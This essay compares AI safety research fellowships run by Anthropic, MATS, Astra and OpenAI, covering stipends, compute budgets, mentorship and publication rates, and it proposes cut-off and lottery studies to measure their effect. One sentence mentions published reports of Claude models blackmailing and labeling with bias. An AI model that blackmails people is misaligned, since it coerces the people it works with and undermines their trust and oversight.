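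Constellation also quotes some fellows on their supervision. Harry Mayne, from the spring 2026 cohort, writes that working with Owain Evans taught him how to do empirical research and communicate it. Aryan Bhatt, who now runs a team at Redwood Research, writes that his mentor there taught him a lot about doing good research. Constellation chose these quotations to attract applicants, so they show what good supervision can achieve but are weak evidence of what fellows typically receive.

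OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is the closest copy of Anthropic's design. OpenAI supplies the mentors, and fellows can work at Constellation or remotely. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end of the program. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, fellows receive credits for OpenAI's public interface but have no access to its internal systems.

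| Program | Length | Pay | Compute | Mentors' employer | Internal models | Visas | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program (2026) | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month | Mostly Anthropic | Mostly no | No sponsorship; must be able to work in the US, UK or Canada | Possible |
| MATS (winter 2027) | 12 weeks | $1,600 a week, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 per four weeks | Many organizations | Unknown | J-1 support for the US, none for the UK | 6 to 12 months |
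| Astra (September 2026) | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Up to $15,000 a month | Several organizations | Unknown | J-1 and F-1 support | Unknown; 3 months in the previous round |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship (September 2026) | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount unknown | API credits, amount unknown | OpenAI | No | Unknown | Unknown |

Visa rules can matter more than pay. MATS arranges J-1 visas, which admit exchange visitors to the United States, and reports that roughly half its fellows are international. Anthropic requires fellows to have the right to work in one of the three countries it accepts, so a strong applicant in Brazil or India without that right can join MATS but not the Anthropic program.

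### What one fellow costs

Anthropic spends about $125,000 on each fellow, not counting benefits, workspace and mentors' time. This includes $65,450 in pay (17 weeks at $3,850 a week) and $60,000 in compute (four months at $15,000 a month).

cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) gives weekly rates of $1,250 for the MATS stipend and $2,000 for compute in autumn 2026, equivalent to the advertised $5,000 and $8,000 a month. Over the ten-week program, that comes to $12,500 in stipend and $20,000 in compute, or $32,500 in all, plus housing, meals and travel.

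| Program | Stipend | Compute | Total | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first cohort (6 months) | $54,600 | $60,000 | $114,600 | $19,100 |
| Anthropic, 2026 (4 months) | $65,450 | $60,000 | $125,450 | $31,400 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 (10 weeks) | $12,500 | $20,000 | $32,500 | $14,100 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical (12 weeks) | $19,200 | up to $48,000 | up to $67,200 | up to $24,300 |
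| Astra, September 2026 (5 months) | $42,000 | up to $75,000 | up to $117,000 | up to $23,400 |

Per calendar month (the last column), Anthropic spent more than twice as much on a fellow as MATS did in autumn 2026, but only about 30% more than MATS will spend in winter 2027 on a technical fellow who uses the whole compute budget.

Anthropic's higher pay more than accounts for the remaining difference of about $7,100 a month. An Anthropic fellow receives over $9,000 a month more than a winter MATS fellow, who can spend about $2,300 a month more on compute. Free housing, meals and travel reduce the pay gap but are unlikely to close it. Over a full year, Anthropic's stipend would come to about $200,000, Astra's to about $101,000 and MATS's to about $83,000. A recent graduate might accept any of these, but an experienced software engineer with a mortgage, the kind of person Anthropic first had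 in mind, might be able to accept only the highest.

An autumn MATS fellow who stays for the six-month extension receives another $7,680 a month plus $8,000 a month for compute, or $94,080 in all. This brings the total to about $127,000 before housing and other support. MATS supports one person for more than eight months with almost exactly what Anthropic spends on four. The longer period could suit a project that needs time to fail and start again, while Anthropic's higher pay should attract people who would have to give up more to join.

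At $125,000 per fellow, the program's 200 fellows so far come to about $25 million, including the cost of letting current fellows finish. This figure is rough because fellowships have varied in length and some fellows won't spend their whole compute budget. Any compute money spent on Claude also goes back to Anthropic, whose real cost is only that of running the model.

Mentors' time, by contrast, raises the estimate. If a mentor costs Anthropic as much as a senior resident and spends five hours a week on a fellow, that time adds roughly $14,000 to $20,000 over 17 weeks. The research those mentors would otherwise have done may be worth more than that.

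A compute budget of $15,000 a month is generous for most of the fellows' published experiments. Over four months, it would cover three runs the size of the $18,000 one in the weak-to-strong study. As more research consists of directing agents, compute may limit fellows more than it has so far. That might also explain why MATS raised its budget so fast.

### One employer's questions or a wider choice

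The Anthropic Fellows Program favors research that Anthropic wants done, because most of its mentors come from the company and pitch projects that fit its priorities. Fellows therefore start with a question that at least one expert thinks is worth answering, and Anthropic may use the result. Petri became part of Anthropic's testing of every new Claude model. Fellows also work for months with people who can recommend hiring them if they do well.

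The Anthropic Fellows Program covers a narrower range of questions than outside programs. Someone who wants to work on pure theory, or on laws that would restrict AI companies, will find more suitable mentors at MATS or in Astra's governance stream. Fellows may also avoid findings that would embarrass Anthropic. It is some reassurance that they have published reports of blackmail and biased labeling by Claude models, but outsiders see only the projects that mentors chose to pitch.

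Anthropic, MATS and Constellation all promise roughly weekly supervision meetings, and MATS and Constellation add a research manager, so Anthropic does not appear to promise closer supervision than the other programs. Its advantage more likely comes from having fellows work alongside a team whose members share methods, code and plans.

The programs share some mentors. MATS lists Samuel Marks and Kyle Fish of Anthropic as mentors, and both are also potential mentors in Anthropic's program. Evans co-mentored the subliminal learning project for Anthropic and also supervises Astra fellows. A newcomer might therefore have the same supervisor in Anthropic's program as in MATS, but would earn $3,850 a week instead of $1,600.

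### A version for senior people

In the Residency, people who have already led major technical work choose a placement of six weeks, three months or six months. Each gets an Anthropic mentor, a compute budget and access to frontier models. They need no background in machine learning and get time to study it. Their pay is 1.75 to 2.5 times the fellows' stipend and would total $175,000 to $250,000 over six months.

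Anthropic says that as models improve, research depends more on the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing, which senior people in quantitative fields often already have. That fits its shift away from junior hiring. But the residency's design is slightly at odds with this reasoning, because residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. Six weeks also leaves a physicist new to machine learning little time to develop an agenda.

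MATS launched its own Residency a few months earlier, on almost opposite terms. It pays residents $155,000 to $285,000 a year for six to 24 months, sets no fixed limit on compute, and lets them pursue their own agendas. It also offers visa support and up to $25,000 for relocation, and has a track for people founding a new organization. MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year and asks every applicant what they would do if not offered a place.

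A professor who wants to move into safety research could use either program. Anthropic's pays more and offers a quick look at work inside a leading AI company. MATS is better suited to research that might take two years and might not interest Anthropic.

### A version for other disciplines

The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship pays $100,000 to $167,000 for about four months (January 12 to May 8, 2027), which is 1.5 to 2.5 times what an ordinary fellow earns in the same time. Anthropic asks for a completed or nearly completed doctorate, or equivalent research experience, in a field such as philosophy or law. Applicants also need practical experience with Claude and the right to work in the United States. Fellows work in San Francisco by default and can work remotely only in some cases. Crawford (2026), in *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic*, shared the call on The Faculty Lounge,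 a blog about law and academia, 12 days before the deadline.

These fellows still get a mentor and a defined project, but they bring expertise the mentor may lack. A philosopher might write difficult ethical cases, an economist might write modeling problems with known answers, and a legal scholar might build a dataset on AI policy. Some of this work will become tests of Claude, and some will become training environments for it. That is presumably why these fellows can use Anthropic's internal evaluation tools, which most safety fellows don't have.

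The duties in the posting do not include publishing, so a fellow could improve Claude's legal reasoning as asked and leave no public record of the work. If Anthropic counts these people as fellows in future figures, the fellows' publication rate could fall even if safety fellows publish as much as before.

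## How much of the outcome the program caused

Anthropic's hiring and publication rates describe what fellows went on to do, but they don't show how much of it the same people would have done without the program. Anthropic has published nothing on that question, which is normal in the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) is an audit of 17 training programs, including Anthropic's and MATS, by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety. None of the programs had published a comparison with its rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

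MATS was among the more open of the 17, so its results are the best ones to set beside Anthropic's.

### What MATS reports about its alumni

MATS's main claim has become less precise over time, as have some of Anthropic's. In an autumn 2025 recruitment posting, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni "who graduated before 2025" were working on AI safety or security. In its next posting, MATS dropped the date and wrote that about 80% of alumni now did so. MATS did not explain its method in either posting.

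An older survey shows how uncertain such a figure can be. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs about their careers, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of those, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. The true share among all alumni was between 36%, if none of the about 85 who didn't respond worked on alignment, and 90%, if all of them did. It was probably somewhat below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

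MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. An unsigned analysis of the results appeared online in May 2026 (MATS, 2026). MATS almost certainly produced it, since it uses MATS's own applicant records and one section title uses the phrase "our composite" for MATS's formula for scoring applicants. Participation was voluntary, and according to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

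Recent cohorts reported fewer publications. The table below totals the survey's figures by cohort, covering 106 of the respondents. It compares them with those in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which uses a separate record of fellows' papers from 2026.

| MATS cohorts | Survey, 2025: had published | Paper records, 2026: had published |
|---|---|---|
| Up to winter 2024–25 | 56 of 73 (77%) | 146 of 199 (73%) |
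| Summer 2025 | 12 of 33 (36%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| Winter 2025–26 | Not surveyed | 12 of 87 (14%) |

Most of the decline is probably because recent fellows have had less time to publish. The summer 2025 fellows had barely finished when they took the survey, and many more of them had a paper by the following spring. Without the newest cohort, MATS's rate in the paper records is 69%, close to the "over 65%" that Anthropic reports for its fellows. The two rates are defined differently, but nothing here suggests that either program's fellows publish much more often than the other's.

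The survey analysis's written conclusions put the share of respondents at AI safety organizations at 50% to 80% or more, but its table has 83% to 100% for every cohort. The table also places all 18 respondents from one group at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), which is hard to believe. These problems make the employment columns too unreliable to use.

The other contradiction is about what alumni gained. MATS writes that alumni mostly named connections and a stronger résumé, and named skills less often. But in its table, better research or technical skills come first, with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The written conclusion holds only if one adds the last three categories together.

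### Why 80% and 35% are not comparable

MATS reports a placement rate of 80% and Anthropic reports over 35%, but the two rates are not directly comparable. MATS counts fellows who work on AI safety anywhere, while Anthropic counts only those who took a full-time safety job at Anthropic.

Suppose two programs have 100 fellows each, and 80 from each end up in safety work. In the first, 35 of those 80 join the company that runs the program. In the second, the mentors come from a dozen organizations, and no employer hires more than 15 fellows. The first program could advertise that 35% of its fellows joined the company, and the second that 80% went into safety work, although their results are the same.

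The figures also differ in timing. MATS counts its alumni by where they work now, and its original claim covered people who had finished at least nine months earlier. Anthropic counts everyone who joined, including any who have since left.

A fair comparison would require the share of Anthropic's fellows who work on safety at any organization, which Anthropic has not published. The share of MATS alumni who joined Anthropic would also help, but MATS has published only a combined total of more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several other organizations.

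### Strong applicants and earlier programs

The simplest other explanation for these results is that the programs admit people who would have done well anyway. Anthropic accepted 32 of 2,000 applicants (1.6%) for its second cohort, according to Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025). MATS made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) for summer 2026, according to its page *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. SPAR, a part-time and unpaid online program, accepted about 20% in autumn 2025.

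If the first cohort had 15 fellows and the second had 32, the other 153 or so belonged to three later cohorts, which averaged about 51 each. This lowers the estimate of hires among fellows who started before July 2026 from about 38 to about 34.

A low acceptance rate does not prove that the people admitted were exceptional, since it also depends on how many weak applications a program attracts. Evidence about entrants' earlier research is more direct. Bilgehan Sel, the student in Virginia Tech's article, was already writing a dissertation on safe decision-making in language models, with an adviser in the same field. He might well have published safety research that winter without Anthropic. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide for applicants, estimates from anecdotal evidence that the typical entrant to a full-time, paid fellowship has one first-author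 paper at a leading machine learning conference, or something equivalent. Anthropic's criteria for the first cohort included previous research experience, although Anthropic was just as interested in people new to safety.

MATS's records show that applications predict later publishing. When a statistical model based on application data compared a fellow who later published with one who did not, it scored the publisher higher 72% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the two most recent cohorts in the test, the best predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's earlier publications. These rates are somewhat inflated because MATS tested the model on the same small groups it had used to build it. Even so, part of what looks like a program's result could be predicted before the program began.

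Some fellows have also been through another program. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS but not Anthropic's. He found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, 12.4% beforehand and 11.1% afterward. MATS fellows were more likely to have done one before (15.1%) than after (6.9%), as one would expect of a program that is hard to get into.

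Clay could include only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, who he estimates are a third to a half of the total. People often leave less competitive programs off their profiles, so the true share with earlier training is probably higher. He found that about 80% of alumni were still in AI safety, which matches MATS's claim. But he produced that figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counts as safety work. A reader pointed out that he found only 218 of the 446 alumni MATS claimed, and that some of those he didn't find may have left the field.

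Nobody has published the equivalent figures for Anthropic's fellows. At least a few fellows, such as Christina Lu and Simon Schrodi, were also in MATS, so both programs can count the same job or paper among their results.

### What the program may add

Still, four months of funded research plausibly changes what many people can do. The program gives an engineer with no research record an income, a compute budget, a supervisor who knows which questions are open, and a good chance of a first paper, and few people could arrange all of that alone.

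MATS's 2024 survey gives this view some support. Among respondents, 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. 72% called mentorship the most valuable part or a significant part of what they gained, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. If other fellows matter as much at Anthropic, those who work remotely may miss one of the main benefits. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told MATS that his organization would not exist without the program.

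These statements are weak evidence that the program caused the outcomes, because people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and "possibly" is a very weak claim. Some also described drawbacks. One thought he would have improved more as an engineer if he had stayed in his job, and another said the program had slowed his involvement in AI safety.

The survey's most telling result is that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks these people are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so a program may be taking credit for what its participants' existing motivation would have produced. That concern is reasonable, but the result also implies that about 70% would not have come unpaid. Pay may matter even more to the experienced engineers Anthropic originally had in mind.

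Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, argues that its main purpose is to help people become good researchers much faster than they would alone. He thinks that without such programs, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He writes that MATS turns away many proficient researchers and engineers, some of whom already have AI safety experience.

If the program's benefit is that fellows find research work sooner, a count of hires overstates it. Suppose about 34 former fellows joined Anthropic, and each would otherwise have found similar work six months later. The program would then have added 17 person-years of research, which is useful but far less than 34 full research careers. In the 2024 survey, only 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said it had done so by one to six months.

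### Whether the papers and jobs would have existed anyway

Whether a paper would have been written without the program depends on the mentor as well as the fellow. Anthropic's researchers usually supply the idea, and they were already working with outside collaborators before the program began. Without a fellow, a mentor with a good idea might have given it to a MATS scholar or worked on it later.

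Two of the fellows' projects had close parallels elsewhere. OpenAI did similar work on "misaligned persona" features, and EleutherAI released circuit-tracing software at about the same time as the fellows released theirs. Without the program, something like circuit-tracer would still have appeared within weeks. The program is more likely to have sped up the discovery of subliminal learning, since nobody else seems to have been about to publish the same result.

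Anthropic could test this without much work, using the 93 proposals behind the TASTE study. If fellows turned down some of those ideas, it could check how many became papers anyway, who wrote those papers and how long they took. The comparison would be imperfect because fellows presumably chose the better ideas, but it would show whether rejected proposals are usually abandoned.

The program's effect on hiring is hard to judge because someone else might have filled the same jobs. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it without help and the employer would not have found someone equally good. She cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research programs in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors and managers. If so, Anthropic could probably have filled most of its junior research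 jobs without the program, but it might have made worse choices, since mentors learn a lot about a fellow in four months. Several readers made this point in reply to Thomas-Walters, and she agreed that screening is useful to employers.

It would help to ask hiring managers who else was on the final list and what they would have done if the fellow had not applied.

### Comparing applicants near the cut-off

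Thomas-Walters proposes to find out what happened to applicants who narrowly missed a place. People just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the program. The full version of this method, regression discontinuity, plots the outcome against the application score and tests for a sudden jump at the cut-off. This accounts for higher-scoring applicants tending to do better anyway.

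The programs already have the scores. A researcher could look up every applicant's job and publications 18 months after the admission decision, mostly from public profiles, without disturbing a current cohort. Because applicants gave their data for a different purpose, the programs would need their consent or another legal basis. One reader added that the researchers should publish their definitions and plan before seeing the data, and that whoever classifies the outcomes should not know who was admitted.

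The method works best when selection is imprecise near the admission cutoff, and it seems to be. In three MATS cohorts, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A programming test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. These results cover only admitted applicants, whose scores were high and fairly similar, so they may understate how well applications predict performance among all applicants. The near-misses' scores also fall in that range, however.

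For summer 2026, comparing the people who received the last of the 126 offers with the 63 on the waiting list is better than comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off for mentor review. MATS used its scoring formula to pick about 600 applicants for that review, and mentors then chose almost nobody from the bottom of the group. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off therefore both had almost no chance of a place, so comparing them would not show the program's effect.

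Rejected applicants also try again. About 26% of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Someone who narrowly missed a place at Anthropic may join MATS or Astra a few months later. The study would then measure what Anthropic's program adds to the other options people have. Anthropic should want to know that, but the result would be weaker evidence on whether fellowships work in general.

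A member of ML4Good, which runs training camps, objected that most of a program's value may come from its best two or three participants, while a study of the cut-off compares only the weakest people admitted with the strongest people rejected. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make more difference to people near the cut-off. She also cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues, in which the two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If that is typical, some applicants who will become outstanding are close to the cut-off. Either way, such a study would be more useful for deciding whether to add ten places than for deciding whether the program should exist.

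### Choosing by lottery

A lottery would give cleaner evidence. Anthropic could admit its 40 strongest applicants as usual, then fill the last ten places at random from the next 20. Before the program began, the ten admitted by lottery would differ from the ten rejected only by chance. The program would lose little if its interviewers could not reliably rank those 20 people.

Kidd objected to randomizing places at MATS. He expects very powerful AI within a few years, so he thinks accepting even slightly weaker fellows could be harmful, particularly if they take up the best mentors' time. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and might leave if they could not. The most important results, such as new organizations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

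The point about mentors applies less to Anthropic, because most of its mentors are its own employees and its fellows are admitted before they choose a project. The delay affects any study of careers, but Anthropic could already study its first two cohorts.

Another commenter suggested giving the losers a certificate showing they had qualified. That would be kinder, and would make the result more informative because both groups would have proof that Anthropic rated them highly. Any remaining difference would have to come from the money, supervision and work.

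### How many people a study would need

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the share who succeed with the program and p₂ the share who succeed without it. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

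If 80% of fellows work in AI safety 18 months later and 60% would have done so without the program, the study needs 79 people per group (n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 78.4, rounded up). The table gives other cases. The shares without the program are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

| Outcome | With the program | Without it | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in AI safety anywhere | 80% | 75% | 1,090 |
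| Works in AI safety anywhere | 80% | 70% | 291 |
| Works in AI safety anywhere | 80% | 60% | 79 |
| Has published | 65% | 50% | 167 |
| Joined Anthropic | 35% | 25% | 326 |
| Joined Anthropic | 35% | 15% | 70 |
| Joined Anthropic | 35% | 5% | 24 |

If each Anthropic cohort supplied 15 people on each side of the cut-off, two cohorts would be enough for the last case, and six would be enough to detect a 20-point effect on safety careers. Detecting a ten-point effect would take 20 cohorts, or about five years at four a year. The lottery described above would produce only ten people per group in each cohort, so it would need eight cohorts to detect the 20-point effect. MATS could just about detect a 20-point difference in a single round by comparing the 126 applicants who got offers with the 63 on the waiting list, if nobody on the waiting list got in later. But many of those with offers would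 be well above the cut-off, so the comparison would overstate the program's effect.

A regression discontinuity study needs more people than a lottery because admission and score are closely related, and the analysis has to separate their effects. It needs about 1/(1 − r²) times as many, where r is the correlation between score and admission. If applicants' scores are evenly spread on both sides of the admission cutoff, r² is 0.75 and the study needs four times as many people, or about 316 per group to detect the 20-point effect.

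A study of whether fellowships work in general needs even more people, because some rejected applicants reapply and join other programs. If a quarter of the rejected group gets the same benefit from another program, the measured difference shrinks to three-quarters of its true size, and the study needs about 1.8 times as many people.

A small study could find no significant effect even if the program had a very large one. With 30 people in each group, a result of 80% for the fellows and 70% for the rejected group would have a 95% confidence interval from about 12 points in the rejected group's favor to 32 points in the fellows' favor. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends combining data from several programs, which would give a more reliable answer about fellowships as a whole but a less precise one about Anthropic's.
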